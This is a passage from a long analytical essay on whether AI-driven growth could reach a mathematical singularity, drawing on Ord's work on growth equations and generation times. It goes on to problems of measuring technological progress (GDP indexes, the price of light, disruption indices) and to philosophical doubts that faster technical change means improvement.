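Here A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. Growth is slower than exponential if r is less than 1 and exponential if r is exactly 1. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year. A then becomes infinite after 10 years if r = 2, after 100 years if r = 1.1, and after 1,000 years if r = 1.01.

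Ord explains how economists arrive at a value for r. Let A be the efficiency with which AI researchers use a fixed stock of computers, so that doubling A doubles the amount of research labour. The benefit is smaller when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and when new ideas become harder to find. If λ is the exponent for the first effect (1 means no duplication) and β measures the second, then r = 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2 and efficiency becomes infinite. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, r is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Ord points out that this models an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence.

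He then asks what happens if the speed of progress depends on A in some other way, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A becomes infinite at time t* if the total is finite; otherwise it never does, however fast it grows.

A hyperbola's doubling times keep halving, so their sum is finite, while an exponential's stay the same and add up without limit. The equation dA/dt = A log A falls in between. Its growth rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far, so the hundredth doubling takes roughly a hundredth as long as the first, and A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A never reaches infinity, because the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series grows without limit, though very slowly. If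 A starts at 2 and time is in years, A reaches 2^10 after 2.3 years, 2^100 after 4.6 years and 2^1,000 after 6.9 years. This is the double exponential that Kurzweil preferred.

Such an equation might apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. But the range of growth rates between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. Raising log A to the power 1.01 is enough to make A infinite at a finite date.

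This makes it hard to detect a singularity in advance. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves the result for powers of A and proposes a test based on it. The test plots the logarithm of the speed of improvement against the logarithm of capability, and a slope above 1 suggests that runaway growth is possible. For A log A, the slope is about 1.14 when A is a thousand and 1.07 when A is a million. It is always above 1, yet A stays finite at every date. The proof is sound, but it requires the slope to stay above 1 by a fixed margin as A grows without limit, and nobody can measure that.

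Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the growth equation, nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from a limited stretch of data. His example is a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If that pattern continued, after t months the measure would have grown by a factor of roughly e^(0.05t²), which is finite on every date, even though the early data look like a hyperbola. Likewise, records of population and world output can show that growth sped up, but not that it was heading for infinity.

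### How long each round takes

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but people or machines have to design, build and train each new system. Ord calls the time needed for each round the "generation time", and it matters more than the size of the improvements.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a simple case in 1985. Human researchers have been doubling the speed of computers every two years, and programs running on those computers then take over the research. Each doubling makes the programs twice as fast, so the next one takes half the time. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. They add up to 4 years, at which point computers are infinitely fast.

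Suppose, however, that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings happen as before, but each later one takes three months.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Years taken, no floor | Years taken, floor of 3 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
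| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.999996 | 7.75 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | just under 4 | 27.75 |

With the floor, growth is exponential from the fourth doubling onward, and speed never becomes infinite. Even a floor of three seconds would remove the singularity. But with the three-month floor, computers would still be a million times faster in under eight years, so the absence of a singularity is not very reassuring.

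The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speeds in Solomonoff's example don't have to double with each generation of computers for the total time to be finite. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, the total is about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit.

Ord turned this into a general theorem. Let T_n be the time that round n takes, and let ΔA_n be the capability gained in that round. Then A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

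Σ T_n is finite and Σ ΔA_n is infinite.

In words, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to more than any finite amount. Ord names the time requirement after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone could complete infinitely many steps. This follows because, if only finitely many rounds fit before a given date, capability on that date is a finite sum of finite gains. If infinitely many fit and their gains add up without limit, capability passes every finite level before the time runs out.

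Large gains therefore can't compensate for slow rounds. If round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, A grows extremely fast but stays finite on every date, because the times have no finite sum. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, the times add up to about 100.6 years, and A becomes infinite then. After a century, though, A has risen by only about 516, and the loop has run more than 10^223 times. Growth that reaches a mathematical singularity can thus be much slower than growth that never does, at least until the last few months before the singularity.

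Generation time also differs from doubling time, which people quote more often. Suppose each round takes three months and squares the capability A, which goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The round from 256 to 65,536 contains eight doublings of about eleven days each, and the next round contains sixteen. The doubling time shrinks toward zero, but A never becomes infinite because only four rounds fit into a year.

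Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology takes decades, and improving the way companies train a model takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold (the software around the model) in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. He therefore thinks the default outcome of an intelligence explosion is growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Economists' equations had made such growth look like a curiosity. He also suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

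### Infinity in the world and infinity in the measure

All of these results assume that A is a number on some scale, and the choice of scale can change the shape of the growth curve. An ordinal scale only ranks values, while a cardinal scale also makes the distances or ratios between them meaningful.

Chess ratings are a good example. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by 10. Suppose a chess program gains 100 points a year on an opponent that never changes. Its rating rises linearly, but its odds of winning rise exponentially, by 78 percent a year. Both descriptions are correct. Ord says it is unclear which is better, and that overall measures of AI progress have the same problem.

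The choice also affects the slope test. The slope is 1 when we measure chess strength by odds and 0 when we measure it by Elo, although the games are the same. Jafari and colleagues list the choice of capability measure as a limitation, but they also claim that rescaling the individual test scores doesn't change their slope, which the chess example contradicts.

Whether there is a singularity depends less on the choice of measure. Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever one grows without limit, so does the other. Odds and Elo ratings are similar because Elo ratings depend on the logarithm of the odds, which grows without limit whenever the odds do. Similar measures can differ in whether growth is linear, exponential or faster, but if one becomes infinite on a certain date, so does the other.

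Other measures differ. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 tasks in every 100, and its failure rate then falls steadily to zero over ten months.

| Month | Failures per 100 tasks | Success rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9 | 1 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
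| 10 | 0 | 100% | infinite |

The last column is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in month 10, while the success rate rises in a straight line to 100 percent. The system stops making mistakes on these tasks in month 10, but nothing else unusual happens to it then.

Physicists call an infinity of this kind a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the way they measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole, published in 1916, contained two infinities, one at the centre and one at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon disappears if they describe positions and times differently, while the one at the centre remains under every description.

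One can remove any infinite number in this way, just as a different choice of labels made the growth of Chalmers's G level off. So we should ask whether the event that the number describes could happen. The singularity in the table could, because it only requires a system that makes no mistakes on a set of tasks. Solomonoff's computers could also have a finite measure, the time they need for one operation, which falls to zero after four years. But no computer can complete an operation in no time, so his singularity is impossible on any scale.

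This matters for one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of that person's work. Its time horizon is then 6.6 hours, because its chance of getting that far without a fatal mistake is 0.9^6.6, or about a half. With a 1 percent chance of a mistake, the horizon is 69 hours, and with a 0.1 percent chance it is 693. As the chance of a mistake goes to zero, the horizon goes to infinity.

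Horizons have been growing exponentially, or perhaps faster. METR's longest tasks take about 16 hours, so it can't measure horizons beyond that. Ord's objection would apply even if METR had an endless supply of longer tasks. He says an infinite horizon would mean only that a model could do tasks like those in the test with perfect reliability, however long they were. The model might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas, which the test doesn't measure.

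Under this definition, an infinite horizon doesn't require perfect reliability, because a model that completed 60 percent of tasks at every length would also have one. Ord doubts that growth in horizons would bring generation times down rapidly, since the horizon measures how long a model can work rather than how quickly. An infinite horizon alone would not be a reason to expect an intelligence explosion. Ord adds that the efficiency of AI could also go to infinity in a mathematical model while abilities whose results no computer can check stopped improving.

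### Models that fail near the end

The equations can still be useful. Ord isn't sure whether anyone who works on such models believes that the real quantity will become infinite. The models' defenders claim only that they describe growth well for a while, and better than an exponential would. In Newton's law of gravity, the force between two point-like masses also grows without limit as the distance between them goes to zero. Astronomers still use the law to predict the motions of planets, which have surfaces and would collide long before that distance reached zero.

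In Ord's account of how an intelligence explosion might unfold, growth is exponential at first, while humans do the research. As AI takes over more of the research, the rounds of improvement get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

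Suppose each round doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later round is 10 percent shorter than the one before, until the rounds reach a floor of one month. Without the floor, capability would become infinite after exactly ten years. A model that ignores the floor is still exactly right for the first 24 rounds, which take just over nine years and raise capability about 17-million-fold. It goes wrong only in the last ten months before its predicted date. Someone who rejected the model at the start because nothing can be infinite would have rejected a correct forecast of the first nine years. Slower growth would not necessarily be safe either. Ord notes that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

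This defence shows that a model with an infinity in it can be a sensible description of the world, but not that any particular model will hold until shortly before its asymptote. The doomsday formula described a roughly thirtyfold rise in population, then failed three decades before its date, when there were around 6 billion people. It failed because families in richer countries had fewer children, not because population had reached an ultimate limit; billions more people have been born since. The formula left out this change in family size, and its close fit to two thousand years of data gave no hint of it. World output has risen about 46,000-fold in Roodman's data, but since 1990 it has grown more slowly than his model predicts. He thinks the slowdown could be permanent or a pause of a century or so, and he can't tell which from the curve.

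## Whether technological progress can be measured as one quantity

A growth curve needs a quantity to plot, but technology as a whole, like intelligence, has no obvious unit. Technology cures infections, moves freight and stores photographs, and nobody knows how to measure these on a common scale. Roodman expresses twelve thousand years of output in 1990 dollars, so he treats a Stone Age harvest and a year's production of microchips as different amounts of the same thing. Kurzweil makes a similar assumption when he measures change in "years of progress".

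### Measures that disagree

People have proposed several proxies for overall progress, and the table compares six of them over the twentieth century. The figures for milestones, GDP and the peak in patents come from Huebner (2005), *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*. Reason's *Creative Accounting* is the source for patents after the peak. The computing figure follows from the doubling times Kurzweil reported.

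| Measure | What happened in the 20th century |
| --- | --- |
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | Rose more than a hundred-billion-fold, at an increasing rate |
| World GDP per person | Rose 9.6-fold |
| American output per hour of work | Rose, but about half as fast in 1973–1995 as in 1947–1973 |
| Important inventions and discoveries per year | More than in the 19th century |
| The same, per person | Fewer than in the 19th century |
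| American patents per person | Peaked in 1916, halved by 1985, regained half of the loss by 1999 |

Some of these rows measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. GDP measures how much people produce, while a yearly count of inventions measures how much is new. Technology can keep accumulating even if less is added each year. The two rows on inventions come from the same list, but they differ because world population grew 3.77-fold during the century, faster than the number of inventions.

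Whether progress sped up depends on the measure. Between 1973 and 1995, computing power per dollar doubled at ever shorter intervals, but output per hour grew more slowly than before, and patents per person fell and then recovered. Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

### The index-number problem

Real GDP looks like the best candidate, because it covers nearly everything people sell and combines it by an explicit rule. Prices serve as the weights, so a computer that costs as much as ten haircuts counts as much as ten haircuts. But prices change, and they change most for the goods that technology improves most. Suppose an economy makes only two things:

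| | Made in year 1 | Price in year 1 | Made in year 2 | Price in year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Haircuts | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

At year 1 prices, output was worth 200 in year 1 and 10,100 in year 2, so it rose 50.5-fold. At year 2 prices, it was worth 201 in year 1 and 300 in year 2, so it rose about 1.5-fold. Both calculations are correct, but year 1 prices give computers more weight because computers were rare and expensive then and almost free in year 2. Economists call this the index-number problem.

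Many statistical offices now deal with this problem by chaining. They compare each year only with the next, at the prices of those two years, and multiply the yearly changes together. Suppose the economy above passed through a middle stage, with 10 computers at 10 each and 10 haircuts at 15. Chaining the two steps gives a 25-fold rise if each step uses its earlier prices and a 2.2-fold rise if each uses its later prices. These results are much closer together than those without chaining. If prices and quantities changed at steady percentage rates and statisticians updated the prices continuously, both methods would converge on about a 6.8-fold rise.

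Chaining therefore fixes a real defect, because it avoids valuing today's computers at 1960 prices. However, the result now depends on the path that prices and quantities take. Suppose two economies start with the same goods at the same prices, end with the same goods at the same prices, and always spend 100 on computers. In the first, haircuts double in price before computers become cheap. Computers then make up a third of all spending while their number grows, and a continuously chained index rises 4.6-fold. In the second, computers become cheap before haircuts double in price. Computers then make up half of all spending while their number grows, and the index rises tenfold.

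New goods are a harder problem, because they have no price in the year before they appear. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap course of antibiotics would probably cure today, but there were none for him to buy. The economist John Hicks suggested in 1940 filling in the missing price with the lowest one at which nobody would have bought the good. If the first computer went on sale at 100, its price fell by half if the missing price was 200, but by 99 percent if it was 10,000. Economists can only estimate that price from how people respond to later prices. Statisticians usually add a new product to a price index some time after it goes on sale, so they record its later price cuts but not the benefit of its becoming available.

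### The price of light

Many new goods do an old job better, and for these we can check official figures against a physical measure of the job. Nordhaus (1994) did this for light in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* People want illumination, but a traditional price index tracks the prices of the things they buy to get it. Suppose an evening's candles cost $1, and a new lamp also costs $1 an evening but gives ten times as much light. An index that tracks candles until people switch and lamps afterwards shows no change, although the price of light has fallen by 90 percent.

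Nordhaus estimated how efficiently people had produced light since Babylonian times and what a fixed amount of it cost. He found that since the beginning of the nineteenth century, traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light, and so understated the growth in output, by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. Spread over about 190 years, that is an error of 3.6 to 3.9 percent a year. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2026) presents his series in terms of labour. A thousand lumen-hours, roughly what an old 75-watt bulb gives in an hour, took more than five hours of work in 1800 and less than a second in 1992.

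The error can't be this large for everything, since haircuts have changed much less than lamps. A household with a thousand times as much light is not a thousand times better off. But light is an important good, and Nordhaus reasonably concluded that official figures may have significantly understated the growth of wages and output since the Industrial Revolution.

It doesn't follow that progress has been accelerating. If statisticians miss one percentage point of growth every year, true growth is higher throughout but speeds up no more than the official figures do. For it to speed up more, statisticians would have to miss more growth now than they used to, and a study of one good can't show that they do.

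### Huebner's count of innovations

Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, argued that innovation has been slowing for more than a century. He used a published list of 8,583 important events in the history of science and technology, kept the 7,198 since the end of the Dark Ages, and divided the number in each year by world population. He fitted a bell-shaped curve, adjusted for population growth, which peaks in 1873. He took the total area under the curve, which is finite, as the economic limit of technology. He estimated that the world had reached 85 percent of that limit in 2004 and would reach 95 percent in 2038. He allowed that the limit might instead lie in the human brain, in which case artificial intelligence could help raise the rate of innovation again.

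Modis's logistic curve also implied a slowdown, but he expected a long, slow decline rather than a plunge, according to an account quoted in *A dark age of Innovation?* (Nova, 2005).

The main criticism is that somebody had to decide which events were important, and Reason calls the list subjective. Huebner answered that subjective criteria do no harm if the compilers apply them consistently. He added that his figures probably understate the decline, because recent entries include more small improvements. The list has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions, for example.

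The answer is reasonable but incomplete, because it is hard for a book of limited length to be consistent over five centuries. Suppose the compilers divided their space equally and listed 20 events for every year of the twentieth century. The rate per person would fall by nearly three-quarters over the century as the population grew, regardless of how much people invented.

World population also includes many people who never had the chance to invent anything. Huebner recognised this, so he divided the number of patents granted to Americans by the American population. This rate peaked in 1916, but its recovery after 1985 doesn't fit a bell curve well. The number of patents also depends on what can legally be patented and on whether companies think patenting is worth the expense.

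Innovation per person would not measure how fast technology advances, even with a perfect list of innovations. Huebner's curve falls to three important events a year per billion people in 2024, the same as the highest rate of the Dark Ages. At that rate, a world of eight billion people would still produce 24 important events a year, while a medieval world of 300 million produced about one. His figures are better evidence that each new idea takes more people than before, which matters to whether progress can continue.

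### Disruptive papers and patents

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, asked something narrower, whether new work replaces older work or builds on it. They analysed 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. Their measure relies on the idea that if a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing them. Take all the papers that appear in the five years after it. Let F be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. The paper's score is

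CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

A score of 1 means completely disruptive, and −1 means completely consolidating. If F is 7, B is 3 and R is 10, the score is 0.2. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The average score for patents in computing and communications fell from 0.30 to 0.06 between 1980 and 2010. In titles, verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance".

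The average score can fall without breakthroughs becoming rarer. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. If a field publishes 100 such papers a year while its total output grows from 1,000 to 100,000, their share falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. Consolidating work can also be great progress. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the structure of electrons was part of Nobel-winning research, yet its score of −0.22 marks it as consolidating.

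The most damaging criticism concerns papers with no references. For such a paper B and R are both zero, so it scores 1 as soon as another paper cites it. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues found that a bug in plotting software had caused a chart in the original study to omit about 970,000 papers that scored 1, although the averages included them. They couldn't get the same commercial database, so they used an open one, where nearly all the papers with that score had no recorded references. They looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references.

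Suppose, for example, that every paper deserves a score of 0, but the database is missing the references of 30 percent of the papers from 1945 and 3 percent of those from 2010. The average score would then fall from 0.30 to 0.03 only because the records became more complete.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the problem was in the critics' database. A fifth of the entries they could check were not research, and the sample included 456 For Dummies guides and some Captain Underpants children's books, which cite nothing. The database used for the original study contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, and it had the references for 45 of those 48. Park, Leahey and Funk also reanalysed their original data using the critics' statistical correction for papers without references. The average disruptiveness score still fell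 by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

Nature published the criticism and the reply on the same day in August 2026. The critics' university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel, announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, while Park's business school, INSEAD, announced that a large decline remains. Both statements are defensible, because the corrected fall of 0.082 is statistically clear but only about a fifth of the original falls of 0.36 and 0.48. This comparison is rough, since the corrected figure also allows for other changes in how authors cite. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, note that the exchange has not settled the debate and say that slow publication and closed data have made it harder to resolve.

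The trend also varies between fields. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) cites a re-analysis that restored missing patent citations and found disruption increasing in several fields central to information technology. Park and colleagues themselves point to studies that found it rising in AI and fetal surgery. Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, quotes Funk, one of Park's co-authors, as saying that citations are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure", meaning ideas and knowledge.

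### A century in a decade

Some forecasts use a unit of progress without providing a way to measure it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They ask readers to imagine everything they would expect by 2125 if technology kept advancing at roughly the rate of the past century, but arriving within a decade. To illustrate the speed, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this compressed history, people land on the Moon in mid-1929, the atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours.

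This unit needs a fixed reference period. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the past hundred years, so their "century of progress" is roughly as much as happened between 1925 and 2025. Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress are measured at the rate of progress in the year 2000, and he estimates that the whole twentieth century contained only 14 to 20 such years. A century of progress in his sense is therefore at least five times as much as in theirs.

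Measuring progress in years at the recent rate also requires fields that can be compared. The unit is clear within a single field that has a steady trend. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a decade of progress is a 32-fold increase, even if engineers achieve it in one year. The unit doesn't work where there is no trend. Airliners cruise about as fast as they did in the 1960s, so at the recent rate even a small increase in speed would take indefinitely long.

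Combining fields into one measure raises the index-number problem again. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed-up to be uneven, with larger gains in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. Suppose that in ten years software makes as much progress as it would have made in 300 years at its old pace, and medicine as much as it would have made in 20. With equal weights, the average is 160 years. If medicine counts for nine-tenths of the total, the average is 48 years. If "a century of progress" means that every field advances by at least a century, the forecast would have failed.

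Their evidence is mainly about research effort, which they measure as the number of human researchers needed to contribute the same amount. They estimate that human effort grows by less than 5 percent a year and that AI's effort could grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched the human total. These figures measure effort, so converting them into years of progress requires a further assumption about how much each extra unit of effort achieves.

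The phrase is still useful for MacAskill and Moorhouse's purpose. They worry that people and institutions would not speed up along with technology, and they compare the situation to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This argument requires many more important inventions to arrive each year. It works about as well if the total is 70 or 150 years' worth of progress, and readers can judge the pace from events they already know.

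### Comparisons that survive

In the economy of computers and haircuts, people made more computers in year 2 than in year 1 and the same number of haircuts, so output rose whatever prices are used to value it. Year 2's output dominates year 1's, so the two can be ranked, just as two minds can be ranked when one is at least as good as the other at everything. The technology of 2000 comes close to dominating that of 1900, because people in 2000 could make nearly everything that people in 1900 could, and many things that people in 1900 couldn't.

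Output in two years can sometimes be ranked even when neither year dominates the other. Suppose barbers had given only 9 haircuts in year 2. Someone who cared only about haircuts would say that output fell. But it would still have risen by at least 39 percent at either year's prices, or at any price ratio between them, so everyone with a reasonable set of weights can agree that it rose, though not that it rose tenfold.

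A single field often has its own unit, such as the lumen-hour in lighting or calculations per second in computing. Such units can show both that the field progressed and that its progress sped up. The unit still has to suit the question. Hours of work per lumen-hour is a good measure of how cheap light has become, but not of how much people benefit from it.

Accelerating change in Kurzweil's sense concerns the speed of technology as a whole, so measuring it requires more than a ranking. Technology was more advanced in 2000 than in 1950, and more advanced in 1950 than in 1900, but we can't tell from that order which half-century brought more progress. Neither period's advances include all of the other's, since the first brought antibiotics and the spread of electricity to ordinary homes, and the second brought microchips and communications satellites.

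Overall growth measured by a chained index can slow even when growth in every field speeds up, because the index's weights change. This could not happen with fixed weights. Suppose growth in the output of computers rises from 40 to 50 percent a year and growth in haircuts rises from zero to 1 percent, while computers become so cheap that their share of spending drops from a half to a fifth. Overall growth then falls from 20 percent a year to 10.8 percent.

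## Whether faster change is improvement

Even if a perfect index of technology rose ever faster, it would show only that technology was accelerating, not that anyone was better off. People use the word "progress" for both advances in technology and changes for the better, which makes the two easy to confuse.

### Change, capability and improvement

Three claims are easy to confuse: more is changing each year than before, people and machines can do more than before, and things are getting better. Clothing fashions change every season without enabling anyone to do anything new. The hydrogen bomb gave governments a new capability, but few people think it made the world better. When a country abolishes torture, life there improves without any new capability.

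The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright became known for his work in logic and long regarded scientific reasoning as the highest form of thought. In the introduction to *The Tree of Knowledge and Other Essays* (1993), he recalls coming to doubt this after the mid-1950s. Industrial technology had transformed how people lived, and he was no longer sure that it had done them more good than harm in the long run. In 1988 he published an essay calling progress a myth, and he later returned to the subject in "Progress: Fact and Fiction".

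According to *Progress by Enlightenment* (Niiniluoto, 2011), von Wright held that no facts about literacy, sanitation or income can prove progress, because progress is a value concept. Suppose literacy in a country rises from 50 to 80 percent. We can conclude that the country has improved only if we assume that it is better for more people to be able to read. Almost everyone accepts that assumption, so it is easy to overlook. The assumption needed for inventions is much less obviously true. Someone who calls a rise from 100 inventions last year to 200 this year an improvement is assuming that inventions on the whole do more good than harm, which the count can't show.

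This doesn't make judgements of progress arbitrary. Niiniluoto separates the definition of progress, which states the aims that matter, from its indicators, which are evidence that people are getting closer to those aims. He draws the distinction for science, but it applies equally well to society. Once we have said we want fewer children to die, a fall in child deaths is excellent evidence of improvement.

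Von Wright's own standard was how well people thrive in their circumstances. Niiniluoto objects that thriving is too easy to fake if it only means being satisfied. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the government keeps people content with a drug. People can also become more satisfied by expecting less. Niiniluoto also points out that progress may have happened even if no law of history makes it necessary.

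Another of von Wright's distinctions helps to explain why "better technology" sounds like an improvement in life. *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963) separates being good as a tool, or good at a task, from the good of a living being, meaning its welfare. A new lock pick may be better than the old one because it opens more doors, but whether it makes anyone's life better depends on who owns it and whose doors it opens.

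### When the means becomes the end

The American historian Leo Marx asked this question in the title of a 1987 essay, "Does Improved Technology Mean Progress?" He answered that it could, but only if people first said what they wanted to progress toward.

He thought earlier generations had known the answer. According to *Technology* (Marx, 2010), the leaders of the American and French revolutions saw science and the practical arts as means to a political end, freeing people from kings, aristocrats and established churches. Better machines were necessary for this but not sufficient. Thomas Jefferson loved gadgets, yet in the 1780s he wanted Americans to leave manufacturing to Europe. He thought a large class of factory workers would endanger the republic, and that happiness and stable government were worth the cost of shipping goods across the Atlantic.

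By the 1840s, many Americans saw the machines themselves as progress. Senator Daniel Webster, speaking at the opening of a New Hampshire railway in 1847, celebrated it as a sign of an entirely new age. Improved technology had gradually become the measure of a society's progress instead of one of its means, though nobody had decided to give up the political aim. Henry David Thoreau complained at the time that inventions were "but improved means to an unimproved end". Marx also blamed the word "technology", which came into general use only in the twentieth century. It sounds like a force that acts on its own, while the earlier term, "the mechanic arts", suggests people at work.

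If Marx is right, people who measure progress by technology may not notice when it stops serving its purpose. This happened in the cod fishery off Newfoundland. For centuries, crews had fished there from small boats, mostly with hooks and lines. From the 1950s, factory trawlers could catch, fillet and freeze fish far from port, and electronic instruments helped them find the shoals. The purpose was to land more fish, and the yearly catch of northern cod did rise at first, to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, but within ten years it had fallen to less than a fifth of that. In 1992 the Canadian government closed the fishery, and some 30,000 people lost their jobs. The ban lasted until 2024.

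The number of cod had fallen to a record low, even though crews were better at catching them than ever. The new equipment helped to hide the decline because trawlers kept finding the remaining shoals, which kept their catch per hour high. Government scientists who relied on those figures greatly overestimated the number of fish.

A new tool can leave everyone worse off when people's choices affect one another. The argument that a tool only adds an option, which people can ignore if they don't like it, is nearly right only for a sensible person living alone. Suppose two boats share a stock of fish and each lands 50 tonnes a year. If one installs sonar, it lands 70 tonnes and the other lands 20. If both install it, they deplete the stock and land 30 tonnes each. Each skipper is better off with sonar whatever the other does, yet both end up with less fish than before. They could solve the problem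 by agreeing on a catch limit, but a list of great inventions would not include that agreement.

Speed itself can also do harm. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe coolants for refrigerators. No one warned that they could destroy the ozone layer until 1974, and governments did not agree on limits until 1987. Suppose that every new technology has one harmful side effect, which people need 20 years to find and correct. If one new technology arrives each year, people are living with 20 uncorrected side effects at any time, and that number rises to 200 if ten arrive each year.

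The benefits would also arrive ten times as fast, so the faster pace could still be worthwhile. That depends on how large the benefits and harms are, and on whether people also get faster at finding the harms.

### Whether evolution climbs

Kurzweil treats technology as the latest stage of evolution, which he believes has always moved toward greater order, intelligence and even beauty. If he is right, the improvement in recent history is not just luck. He defines order as information that fits a purpose, and says the purpose in biological evolution is survival. But bacteria have survived for more than three billion years, so it isn't clear that humans rank above them by this standard.

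In *Full House*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould (1996) argued that evolution as a whole has no upward drive. He accepted that the earliest fossils are bacteria and that the world now also contains oak trees and people. He thought people misread this record because they look only at the most complex creature alive at each time and treat that sequence as the history of all life.

He illustrates this with a drunkard who leaves a bar and staggers along a line between the bar's wall and the gutter, thirty feet away. Each stagger covers five feet and is equally likely to go either way. He can't go through the wall, but if he reaches the gutter he falls in and stays there. He always ends up in the gutter. Starting from the wall, he needs 42 staggers on average, although he has no tendency to move toward the gutter.

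The history of life is more like a crowd of drunkards on a pavement without a gutter. If a thousand of them start at the wall, after 100 staggers they are on average about 37 feet away, and the farthest is probably about 170 feet away. After 400 staggers, the average is 77 feet and the farthest is about 340 feet away. Both distances keep growing even though no drunkard prefers one direction, and each is still most likely to be next to the wall. In Gould's argument, the wall represents the simplest possible form of life. Life had to start near it, so there was much more room to become complex than to become simpler. Bacteria have always been the most common kind of organism.

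Gould tested this way of thinking on the body sizes of planktonic foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures whose skeletons fossilize. He plotted 377 species from three periods in which they diversified. The largest species became larger each time, but the most common size hardly changed. A study by Anthony Arnold, D. C. Kelly and W. C. Parker compared ancestors with their descendants among 342 species and found that a new species was as likely to be smaller than its ancestor as larger. This is better evidence than the most common size because comparing ancestors with descendants directly measures the direction of change. However, the study covers only body size in one group, so it doesn't prove that complexity or intelligence has no preferred direction elsewhere.

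In a January 1997 post to the Extropians list, Clemmensen doubted Gould's conclusion because brains have become markedly larger over time. But the largest brains would have become larger even if evolution had no direction, just as the farthest drunkard gets farther from the wall. To find a drive toward larger brains, researchers would have to show that descendants usually have larger brains than their ancestors, including in lineages already far from the minimum size.

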